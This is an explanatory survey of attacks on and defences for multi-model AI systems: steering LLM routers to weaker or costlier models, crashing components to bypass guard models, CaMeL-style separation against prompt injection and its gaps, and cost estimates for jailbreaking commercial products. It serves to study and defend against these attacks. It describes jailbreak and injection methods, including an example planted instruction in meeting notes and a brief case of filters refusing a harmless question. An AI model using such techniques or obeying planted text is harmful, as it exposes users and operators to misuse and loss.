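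## Routers that an attacker can steer

In mixed-model decoding, both models process every request. A router instead sends each request to only one model, so only that model's safety training applies. The router usually chooses based on the text of the request, which the user writes.

A typical router uses a small scoring program, S, to estimate from a text x how much the question needs the expensive model. The router then applies a threshold τ:

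send x to the strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, otherwise to the weak model

To control costs, the operator scores a sample of ordinary queries and sets the threshold τ so that the desired share, such as half, goes to the strong model. This works only if later queries resemble the sample. The scoring program also has to be cheap to run, or it would use up the savings, so it is usually much simpler than the models it chooses between.

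### Getting the expensive model every time

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, tested whether a user could push any query to the strong model. They attacked four open routers, each set to send about half of all queries to that model. Telling the router that a question was complex didn't work well, so they used black-box optimisation to find a short string of tokens that raised the router's score, and put the same string in front of every query. The search needed only the router's scores and took between 6 and 31 minutes per string on one graphics chip.

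The table gives the share of queries bound for the weak model that went to the strong one instead.

| How the router scores a query | Open-ended questions | Multiple-choice questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation, a learned formula matching queries to models | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Small text classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
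| Language model that rates difficulty | 73% | 95% | 94% |

Shafran and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, using strings made for one router on another whose workings the attacker didn't know. On the multiple-choice questions, these attacks rerouted between 16% and 82% of the queries, depending on the pair of routers.

They then tried 40 of the strings on three commercial routing services, without adapting them. On Unify, 79% to 91% of the weak model's queries moved to the strong one, and the cost of the test rose about 1.7 times. On OpenRouter, nine of the strings moved every query from the cheap model to GPT-4o, raising the cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The other 31 had no effect, but an attacker needs only one that works. Fewer queries moved on NotDiamond, 15% to 21%, but it already sent 82% of the 72 test queries to the strong model, so that result is based on about 13 queries.

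The added text didn't make the answers worse. When GPT-4 was the strong model, the system's score on school mathematics rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, because GPT-4 now answered nearly every question. A few answers began with a comment on the jumbled text and then addressed the question.

A customer who pays a flat price per query could use this attack to get a premium model at the cheap rate. Someone who wanted to hurt the operator could use it to increase its costs.

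Shafran and colleagues call the part of a system that decides which models handle an input its control plane, a term from computer networking. Control plane integrity means that a hostile user can't subvert those decisions. To make this precise, the operator states a policy, for example

(queries sent to the strong model) / (all queries) ≤ ε

and an attack succeeds if it makes the statement false. Control plane integrity can fail even when every answer is correct and harmless, so a test that looks only for harmful answers would miss the failure.

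### Why filtering odd-looking text failed

The strings looked like gibberish, so an operator can detect them with little computation by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a small language model. For one router, a perplexity threshold caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

Shafran and colleagues then changed the search to favour strings whose perplexity matched that of ordinary questions. In their example for the same router, the old threshold caught none of the new queries. The extra requirement reduced the attack's success rate by up to about a third, for example from 100% to 66% against the text classifier on multiple-choice questions. The filter failed because text can look ordinary and still raise a router's score, and the attacker can search for both properties at once.

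A large language model could judge or rephrase every query, but Shafran and colleagues think this would cost too much for a system meant to save money. They also suggest raising the threshold for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often. As with account bans, an attacker can get around this by repeatedly opening new accounts.

### A detector built for this attack

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three attacks on the same four routers. The first was Shafran and colleagues' search, and the second used the router's gradients. In the third, which needed no access to the router, a language model analyzed difficult questions and wrote a fluent opening with similar features.

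Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate above 80%, but this seems to describe only attacks that raise costs. On school mathematics, their attacks succeeded on average about 80% of the time when steering queries to the strong model and 47% when steering them to the weak one. They suggest that added text tends to make a question look harder, whatever the attacker intends.

The attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time against an ensemble in which the four routers voted on where to send each query, compared with 86% to 100% against single routers. All four routers had learned from the same collection of human ratings, which may explain why they shared the weakness.

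Zhang and colleagues' own defence, RerouteGuard, is a small model that checks each query before the router sees it. It compares the query with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. It detected nearly all the test attacks, including the fluent ones that a perplexity filter missed completely. They put its average false positive rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion.

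Zhang and colleagues, who designed RerouteGuard, tested it against attackers who knew about it. An attacker who could see its scores never succeeded. One with full access to its gradients succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the guard. That is a large reduction, but Tramèr and colleagues found that designers' tests of their own defenses often miss stronger attacks. The score-based attack also used a single fixed balance between fooling the router and fooling the guard, so a better search might still succeed. Zhang and colleagues designed RerouteGuard around attacks that raise costs, and they measured attack success only for those.

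### Reaching the least protected model

An unexpected bill is a limited harm. Steering is more dangerous when the models behind a router differ in how reliably they refuse.

Suppose a system has three models, two of which refuse every harmful request while the third answers them all. If the router picks at random, a third of harmful requests get an answer. If an attacker can steer the router, all of them do. In general,

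share answered = Σ<sub>i</sub> (share of requests sent to model i) × (share that model i answers)

Adding more safe models lowers this figure under random routing, but it doesn't help against an attacker who can steer every request to the unsafe model.

Zhang and colleagues measured this with 250 harmful prompts, a mix of plain requests and jailbreaks. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, and Mixtral, the weak one, to 76%. With the router sending half the prompts to each model, the formula predicts 43%, and the measured rates were between 40% and 45%. Even without an attack on the router, using it roughly quadrupled the rate of harmful answers compared with using GPT-4o alone.

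| Router | No steering | Search using the router's scores | Fluent text, no access to the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to past queries | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Small text classifier | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

On the matrix factorisation router, the search sent 96% of the prompts to Mixtral, and the system became almost as unsafe as Mixtral alone. Most other effects were much smaller. Plain requests and short jailbreaks were easier to steer than long jailbreak templates, so the text that jailbreaks a model can interfere with the text that steers the router. But an attacker who reaches a model that is bad at refusing harmful requests may not need an elaborate jailbreak.

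Some systems expose a poorly protected model without any steering, as Bayoumi and colleagues' first design did when its classifier cleared harmful requests.

Attackers don't always want to reach the least protected model, because it may be too weak to help them even if it doesn't refuse. Anthropic relies on this when it sends flagged requests from Fable 5 to an older model, which someone trying to build a cyberattack would rather avoid.

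### Random routing and retries

If the system picks a model at random, nothing in the text can influence the choice, but an attacker who gets a refusal can simply ask again. In the three-model example, the chance of reaching the unsafe model at least once in n tries is

1 − (2/3)<sup>n</sup>

If a router picks at random among three models and one of them is unsafe, an attacker has a 33% chance of reaching the unsafe model in one try, 70% within three tries and 98% within ten. The attacker needs three tries on average, so the attack takes three times as much work as it would if the attacker could steer the router. With one unsafe model among ten, it would take ten tries on average.

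The operator could make retries useless by permanently assigning each account to one model. A third of accounts would then always get the unsafe model, so an attacker would need three accounts on average to reach it. Assigning each question to a fixed model would be an even weaker defense, because a reworded question could count as a new one.

Random routing also defeats the purpose of a router, which is to match each request to a suitable model. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied safety routers, which send each request to the model they predict is least likely to answer harmfully. They used published results for 44 models on 393 requests from a safety benchmark. Choosing a model at random gave harmful output 33.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a safety router and 3.3% for the single safest model.

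That last figure depends on hindsight, since an operator doesn't know in advance which model will do best. When Bhatti and Vaddina chose the model using only other categories of request, the rate was 11.3%, compared with about 8.2% for a router tuned under the same restriction. But in each test the tuned router sent every request to a single model, so its advantage came from picking a better model, not from routing individual requests.

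Always using the lowest-harm model has a drawback too, because that model refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Nobody tried to steer the routers in this comparison, so the gap between a router and a good fixed model could be larger under attack.

Routing also does little against prompt injection, because the router chooses a model before the assistant opens the email or web page that contains the hidden instruction. On the AgentDojo tasks, Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a router that always chose correctly would reduce the attack success rate by at most two percentage points. But one model in their data was already nearly perfect on those tasks, which left little room for improvement.

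### Evidence from deployed products

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it put a router in front of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any preference the user stated, such as a request to think hard. By design, then, a user's wording could influence which model answered. It is an open question whether this made it easier to get answers to harmful requests.

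*PROMISQROUTE*, published by the security company Adversa AI twelve days after GPT-5's release, claims that a jailbreak that had failed on GPT-5 worked once the testers added wording meant to send it to a weaker model. When the testers selected the slower reasoning model themselves, it refused the same jailbreak.

The evidence for a downgrade is weak. Adversa AI showed single examples and gave no success rates. It relied mainly on the speed of the reply to infer which model had answered, and acknowledged in one case that it couldn't be sure. The added wording might have changed how the same model responded, or the jailbreak might have worked by chance on the second attempt. A convincing test would send many prompts repeatedly, with and without the wording, and check which model answered each time, using records that only OpenAI has.

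Later accounts add little to the claim about ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* repeated it and added that the router might choose a model as old as GPT-3.5, but OpenAI doesn't mention older models in its description of the router. Zhang and colleagues cite the case as a real attack but didn't test it. Their experiments show that a safety downgrade is possible with open routers, so the claim about ChatGPT is plausible but unproven.

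SecurityWeek quotes Adversa AI co-founder Alex Polyakov recommending a guard model in front of the router, equally good safety training for every model behind it, or ideally both. A guard would reduce what an attacker gains by steering requests, but a request that got past it would still be more likely to succeed if it reached the model that refuses least. Equally good training directly addresses this difference between the models.

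It would also cover ways to reach a weaker model without fooling the router. In the GPT-5 system, for instance, smaller versions of the models took over once a user reached a usage limit. That rule capped the cost of a steering attack, but it also let anyone reach a smaller model by using up their allowance. This matters for safety only if the smaller versions refuse harmful requests less reliably.

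### Weaknesses in the software between models

Routers are only one of the components that connect models. In *Cascade*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that combine language models with databases, tools and ordinary software. They argue that an attacker can use flaws in the software or hardware to disable a guard model, without having to write text that fools it.

Their main example is a pipeline with a guard model, a main model and a component that rewrites the user's request. The rewriting happens to disrupt many jailbreaks, because they depend on exact wording. But its main purpose is to improve answers, so designers often let requests skip this step if it fails. An attacker who crashes the component through an ordinary software flaw can then get the original wording to the main model.

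The guard and the main model each hold a copy of the request in memory. The attacker causes a memory error that changes only the guard's copy, so the guard approves a different text from the one the main model answers. Retraining the guard wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the text it receives.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the attack would succeed between 57% and 77% of the time. For one version, they multiply the chances that the memory error occurs, that the guard then approves the request, and that the jailbreak works on the main model:

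0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82 ≈ 0.75

This success rate for the whole attack was calculated rather than measured. The calculation uses the chance of a memory error from earlier hardware research, omits the chance that crashing the rewriting component fails, and assumes that the steps succeed independently. The attacker also has to run programs on the same physical machine as the pipeline, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do.

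An operator can prevent the first step by refusing requests whenever a component fails, but this turns a minor fault into an outage for everyone. Refusing requests wouldn't prevent the memory error, which happens while every component appears to be working.

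## Separating what each model may do: the CaMeL design

Developers can defend against prompt injection by dividing the work between two models. One model reads untrusted text but can't take any action, and the other can act but never reads that text. This defence depends much less on how the models react to an attack, whereas a filter, a voting ensemble or a safety-tuned partner protects a system only if at least one model reacts correctly.

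Willison (2023) proposed the first version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It assumes that any model exposed to outside text may follow instructions in that text. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for example to send email. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, connects the two models and stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as VAR2. To summarise an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it, have the quarantined model summarise it, and show the user the summary stored as VAR2. The privileged model never sees the email or the summary.

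Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Two years later, he learned of another flaw.

### A plan, a reader and an interpreter

The quarantined model can't act, but the privileged model's actions may depend on what the quarantined model returns. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes this flaw and presents a system called CaMeL to fix it.

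Suppose a user asks an assistant to email the meeting notes to Bob with a short summary, and mentions that Bob's address is in the notes. Somebody has planted text in the notes that tells any AI model reading them to give a different address for Bob, and to forward the user's other files as well. In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

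```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email(to=address, body=summary, attachment=notes)
```

Here `ask_reader` passes a question to the quarantined model. An interpreter, which is again ordinary software, runs the program line by line.

The instruction to forward other files fails because no line of the program forwards them and the quarantined model has no tools to do so. The changed address, however, deceives the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address, and under Willison's original pattern the notes would be sent to that address.

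CaMeL stops this at the last line. For every value, the interpreter keeps a label, which CaMeL's designers call a capability, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it is labelled as coming from them, however genuine it looks. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a function that receives the action, its arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". A simple policy for email might be

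allow if recipient ∈ trusted addresses, and recipient ∈ readers(body) ∩ readers(attachment)

where the trusted addresses are the user's saved contacts and readers(v) is the set of people allowed to see v. The attacker's address fails both conditions, so the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the user first. Bob's real address passes if he is a saved contact who may read the notes. If he isn't in the contacts, the policy also holds up the honest request.

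### Why the second model can be fully deceived

An attacker who controls every word the quarantined model returns can choose the address and the summary, but can't add a line to the program, change a label or edit the policy, because none of these depends on that model's output.

The guarantee has two parts. The first, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity, is that the assistant takes only actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program follows, but it can't add a new one. The second is that every action satisfies the policy. Both parts depend on the interpreter working correctly and on the labels and policies being right.

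The two models therefore don't need different weaknesses. In an ensemble of filters, text that fools one member often fools the others, but in CaMeL the planted text never reaches the privileged model. Both roles can use the same model, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' experiments.

CaMeL offers little protection when the user is the attacker. The privileged model trusts the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request directly reaches the model that plans and acts. A policy might still block some actions, such as emails to strangers, but the interpreter doesn't judge whether an answer is harmful. An operator worried about weapons questions still needs refusal training and filters.

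An honest user who pastes in text from an attacker creates the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests screening the user's first message for suspicious phrases and links. That would bring back a detector, the kind of defence that did badly in Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests.

### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded.

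AgentDojo's scoring did record two successful attacks, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains. In one, the user had asked the assistant to make a payment described in a document, and the attacker had written the description. In the other, the assistant quoted a hotel review word for word, and the scoring program wrongly counted the quotation as following the attacker's instructions.

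Later tests confirmed CaMeL's security but found a much larger loss of usefulness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran an adaptive attack in which a language model revised an injection over six rounds, given only each version's success rate. It used 57 tasks from three of AgentDojo's four suites. Task completion in the table is for runs without an attack.

| Assistant's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack succeeds, no defence | Attack succeeds, CaMeL |
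|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Adapting the attack made almost no difference against CaMeL, since fixed attacks had also succeeded between 0% and 1.8% of the time. On GPT-4o-mini, the same search raised the success rate against PIGuard, a detector, from 0% to 28%. All the successes against CaMeL were in the travel suite, which also contained the misread hotel review, so some of them may be scoring errors too. However, the attacker had no information about which defence it faced, so it didn't target weaknesses specific to CaMeL.

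Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its policies off and then on, which shows how much separating the two models achieves by itself. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on. The separation was usually enough because, in two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan.

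In two of the five attacks that succeeded, the user had told the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model then wrote a program that would carry out whichever action the file named, so the file's author could choose the action.

But CaMeL completed fewer banking tasks when the policies were on. With the two models that Garby and colleagues tried, it completed 67% and 71% of the tasks without policies, and 37.5% with them for both models. Paying a bill, for example, requires payment details from a file, and a strict policy blocks payments based on untrusted files.

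The loss was much smaller in the original test, perhaps partly because o3 is probably better at writing plans than the small models in the table. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that stronger models lost less with CaMeL. But better planning doesn't let a model complete a task that the policy forbids.

Less strict designs give up some security to keep the assistant more useful. Progent checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments, but doesn't track where the data came from. In Ma and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, the assistant completed 63.2% of tasks under Progent, which let 7.7% of adaptive attacks through. Narisetty and colleagues aimed a handmade attack at the language model that writes Progent's rules. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack, possibly because its softer wording was also less persuasive to the assistant.

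### What can still go wrong

The policy in the example controls who receives the email, but not whether the summary is true. Text planted in the notes could make the quarantined model report the wrong deadline, and the email would still go to Bob because he is allowed to receive it. The summary could also contain a false instruction for Bob to follow himself. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such harms from its aims.

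Side channels are another gap. They reveal a secret through how a program behaves instead of the data it sends. If a program emails somebody only when a bank balance is above some amount, the email reveals that the balance is above that amount, even if the text doesn't mention it. CaMeL blocks this simple case, but Garby and colleagues describe an indirect version that it misses. The program checks the balance, sets a variable on only one branch of that check, and later uses the variable to decide whether to send the email. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the line that sets it runs. If the program skips that line, the variable stays unlabelled, even though the balance determined whether the line ran.

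CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the interpreter, where it doesn't track labels. Whether an attempt failed can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could leak the secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. An outsider can't write the plan, so they would need to find a user's request that happened to produce a suitable one. Nobody has measured how often such plans occur.

The policies and labels can also be wrong. If the system labels shared notes as the user's own work, the attacker's address may pass as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specified how to assign the first labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter mistakenly treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

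Users have to write and maintain the policies, and approve or reject any action the policies leave undecided. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, praised the design but worried about both tasks. People constantly asked for approval may start agreeing to everything. Even the security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged. If the user in the example approves the unfamiliar address without checking it, the attacker gets the notes.

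### Later versions

Garby and colleagues built an assistant, Randori, that keeps the separation but loosens the policy. The privileged model can mark certain values in the plan as acceptable for a sensitive action, but only before the system reads any outside text. A computer-checked proof rules out leaks through skipped lines. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with its protections on, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were in a task where the user had asked the assistant to make whatever payment was listed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

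*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model has to write the whole plan before the system has looked at the screen, so the plan needs a branch for each thing that might appear. The plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the new system completed 28% on the first try and 57% within five tries.

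When an assistant operates a computer through its screen, an attacker can do a lot of harm without adding an action to the plan. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the assistant clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering. A policy does little to prevent it, because a click at given coordinates has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

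They tried two extra checks, comparing the screen with the web page's underlying code and asking a second vision model to confirm each choice. Versions of their attacks got past both. The second check again relied on a model to detect attacks, and it raised the token cost from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of an undefended assistant.

The guarantee can also fail when several CaMeL assistants work together. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' main example, a coordinating assistant got information about job applicants from a database assistant, summarised it, and asked a third assistant to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. Because the summary was part of the coordinator's request, the third assistant's privileged model read it as trusted text and included an extra email to an outsider in its plan. Each assistant followed its own plan correctly. Willison warned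 in 2023 about passing one model's output to another in this way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between assistants separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested five models on 949 fixed attacks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each assistant ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of harmless professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, ordinary CaMeL reduced completion by 13.4 points, and multi-CaMeL by less than one more.

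## What it costs to break deployed safeguards, and whether cost counts as security

CaMeL's protection doesn't weaken when an attacker has more time, money or skill, provided that its interpreter, labels and policies are correct. The filters around commercial chatbots have no such guarantee, so their value depends on how much of each an attacker needs to get past them. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated those requirements for products from four companies.

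### Four products under the same attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The tests sent requests through each company's programming interface, so they covered each model together with whatever filters surrounded it.

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, for framing, disguising or following up on a harmful request. A program combined these at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The test was static, meaning that the attacks did not change in response to a product's refusals.

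The requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each field had 72 requests, and an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than four. They ran an attack on all 72 requests only if it also survived a second round.

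| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks.

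An automatic grader scored the answers. When people checked 600 of its verdicts, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zeros for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are less doubtful, because the check included 200 attempts on these two models and people found no successful jailbreaks among them.

### What the dollar figures measure

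The averages in the table are FAR.AI's total spending on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before one succeeds

They assume that the attacker tries each attack on eight requests and continues to the remaining 95 of the 103 only if it works on at least half of those eight. If a tenth of attacks pass this first check, each attack takes an average of 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5 queries. The estimate also accounts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

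By this method, a first jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field, except in biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either product. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts both products at under $300, using the lower averages. It also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every field tested, which doesn't match the technical results for biology.

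For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is "more than $14,200". This is a statistical lower limit, not a budget at which testing stopped, because FAR.AI ran its full fixed set of attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed, since a higher rate would almost certainly have produced a success. Finding a successful attack at random would then take more than about 330 tries on average, and Timm and colleagues convert that kind of limit into money. The limit is the same for both products in all five fields, so we can't use it to tell which is stronger.

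An attacker who adapts might pay much less than $14,200. The automated search that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5's classifiers in 2025 cost $330 in queries, although designing it took months of research. The estimates also depend on what companies charge per query. If a company halved its price, breaking its safeguards would cost half as much, even though the safeguards had not changed.

### A minimum standard

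FAR.AI published the results together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers the same five fields. To meet the standard, a product must have no known or easily discovered weakness that lets the listed techniques, alone or combined, reliably get usable help with an attack. The standard requires only resistance that developers can achieve with publicly described defences already in commercial use. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, adding separate input and output filters, and training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's.

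The first version of the standard leaves out attacks that search against a live product, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on every request would cost too much. A product that passes may therefore still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, although any product that fails has a serious weakness. Even a modest shared test is useful because developers have mostly compared their safeguards with their own earlier ones. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare.

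In November 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, FAR.AI, 2026) reported that this newer Chinese model helped with only 0.3% of harmful requests when the researchers asked directly. When they wrote the opening of its answer for it, it helped with up to 99.4%.

According to the testing company Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single jailbreak attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 44% for Gemini and 13% for GPT. These figures are for single breaks, so we can't compare them directly with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

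### More layers, or better ones?

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic put its first classifiers around Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a multilayered defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. Claude Fable 5 had a model trained to refuse, a probe and an external classifier. But the leaderboard doesn't list the layers in each product, and nobody outside the companies could switch a layer off to see what it contributed, so the results can't show how much of the gap comes from combining models.

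The biology results suggest that resistance to attack depends heavily on what developers train the layers to recognise. Grok and Gemini each resisted the random attacks in biology but not in the other four fields, even though each product had the same developer across all five. FAR.AI's expert found ten attacks that were universal for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other fields.

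In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gave two reasons for the difference: companies started with biology, and dangerous biology is easier to separate from legitimate work than dangerous chemistry is. Another possibility is that Grok and Gemini have an extra filter that covers only biology, in which case composition would explain the difference after all.

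Anthropic's experiments are better evidence that adding layers can help. In its early tests, putting classifiers around the same model stopped most machine-generated jailbreaks. Those attacks were also static, but the comparison isolates the effect of the classifiers. The Kimi result shows why a second layer could be useful. An attack that starts the model's answer for it can defeat the model's training to refuse, but an output filter can still recognise the dangerous instructions that follow.

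Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for AI models, distinguishes refusals by the programming interface from refusals by the model. Similar records for FAR.AI's attacks would show which layer stopped each attack, but not whether the next layer would have stopped it too. To find that out, a company would have to run the same attacks with one layer removed at a time.

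Some layers also make others work better. Gleave's first choice is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because a jailbroken model often still writes openly about its harmful task. His second is to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, partly because this makes its reasoning easier to monitor. He is more cautious about probes. They take little compute, but he thinks they can make a system's defences fail together because they all depend on the same internal activity. In Anthropic's tests on recorded attacks, by contrast, a probe and a text classifier complemented each other better than two text classifiers did.

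A strict threshold can also make a product look stronger. Timm and colleagues scored only harmful requests, so their ranking doesn't reflect how many harmless ones each product blocks. Fable 5's filters were unusually strict at launch, and Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that he was switched to an older model for asking how sake ferments. Strictness probably isn't the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.8 had less strict cyber classifiers and also withstood every attack. But without comparing the products at equal false refusal rates, we can't tell how much of the gap another company could close by tightening its existing filters.

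### Is a high price the same as security?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure in the cryptographic sense just because breaking it takes a few days of computing time. They accept that security can depend on the amount of computation an attack requires, as it does in modern encryption. But they say that amount must be more than any attacker could manage, and attackers can run a cluster of graphics chips for 24 hours.

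A 128-bit encryption key has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. A machine that tried a trillion per second would need about 10<sup>19</sup> years to try them all, and each extra bit would double that time with almost no extra work for the user. By contrast, a $330 search made a thousand times more expensive would cost $330,000, which a government or a large criminal group could still pay.

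Developers have a narrower aim. Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) likewise focuses on misuse by people and groups other than states. Monitoring is only one of the five measures it covers, along with keeping dangerous material out of the training data, post-training, controlling who has access, and testing before release.

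A defence that takes modest effort or money to break can be enough against such attackers. Someone working alone who can't write software may give up after an evening of refusals, and someone with $500 can't pay for a search that costs $14,200. A government can hire specialists for months, so the same expense hardly affects it. Such a defence may still stop most of the people who would try to break it, even though Nasr and colleagues are right that it can be broken.

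For people with little money, though, the price of breaking one product matters less than the price of the cheapest alternative:

price to the attacker = lowest price among the models capable enough for the task

Someone who is refused by Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 for about $100 to $200. In effect, the attacker routes requests to the least protected model, so Fable 5's safeguards protect only the capabilities that less protected models lack. Models that anyone can download make this worse. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading downloadable model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

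### When one success serves many people

A cost that would stop a lone attacker may not stop a group that shares the result. If finding a universal jailbreak costs C, m people share it, and each pays u to use it, then

cost per person = C / m + u

Suppose that developing a jailbreak costs $30,000 (C), enough to pay a specialist for several weeks, and that using it costs each person $10 (u). One person working alone would pay $30,010, but a thousand users splitting the development cost would pay $40 each. If somebody posts the jailbreak online, later users pay only the $10 and need little skill.

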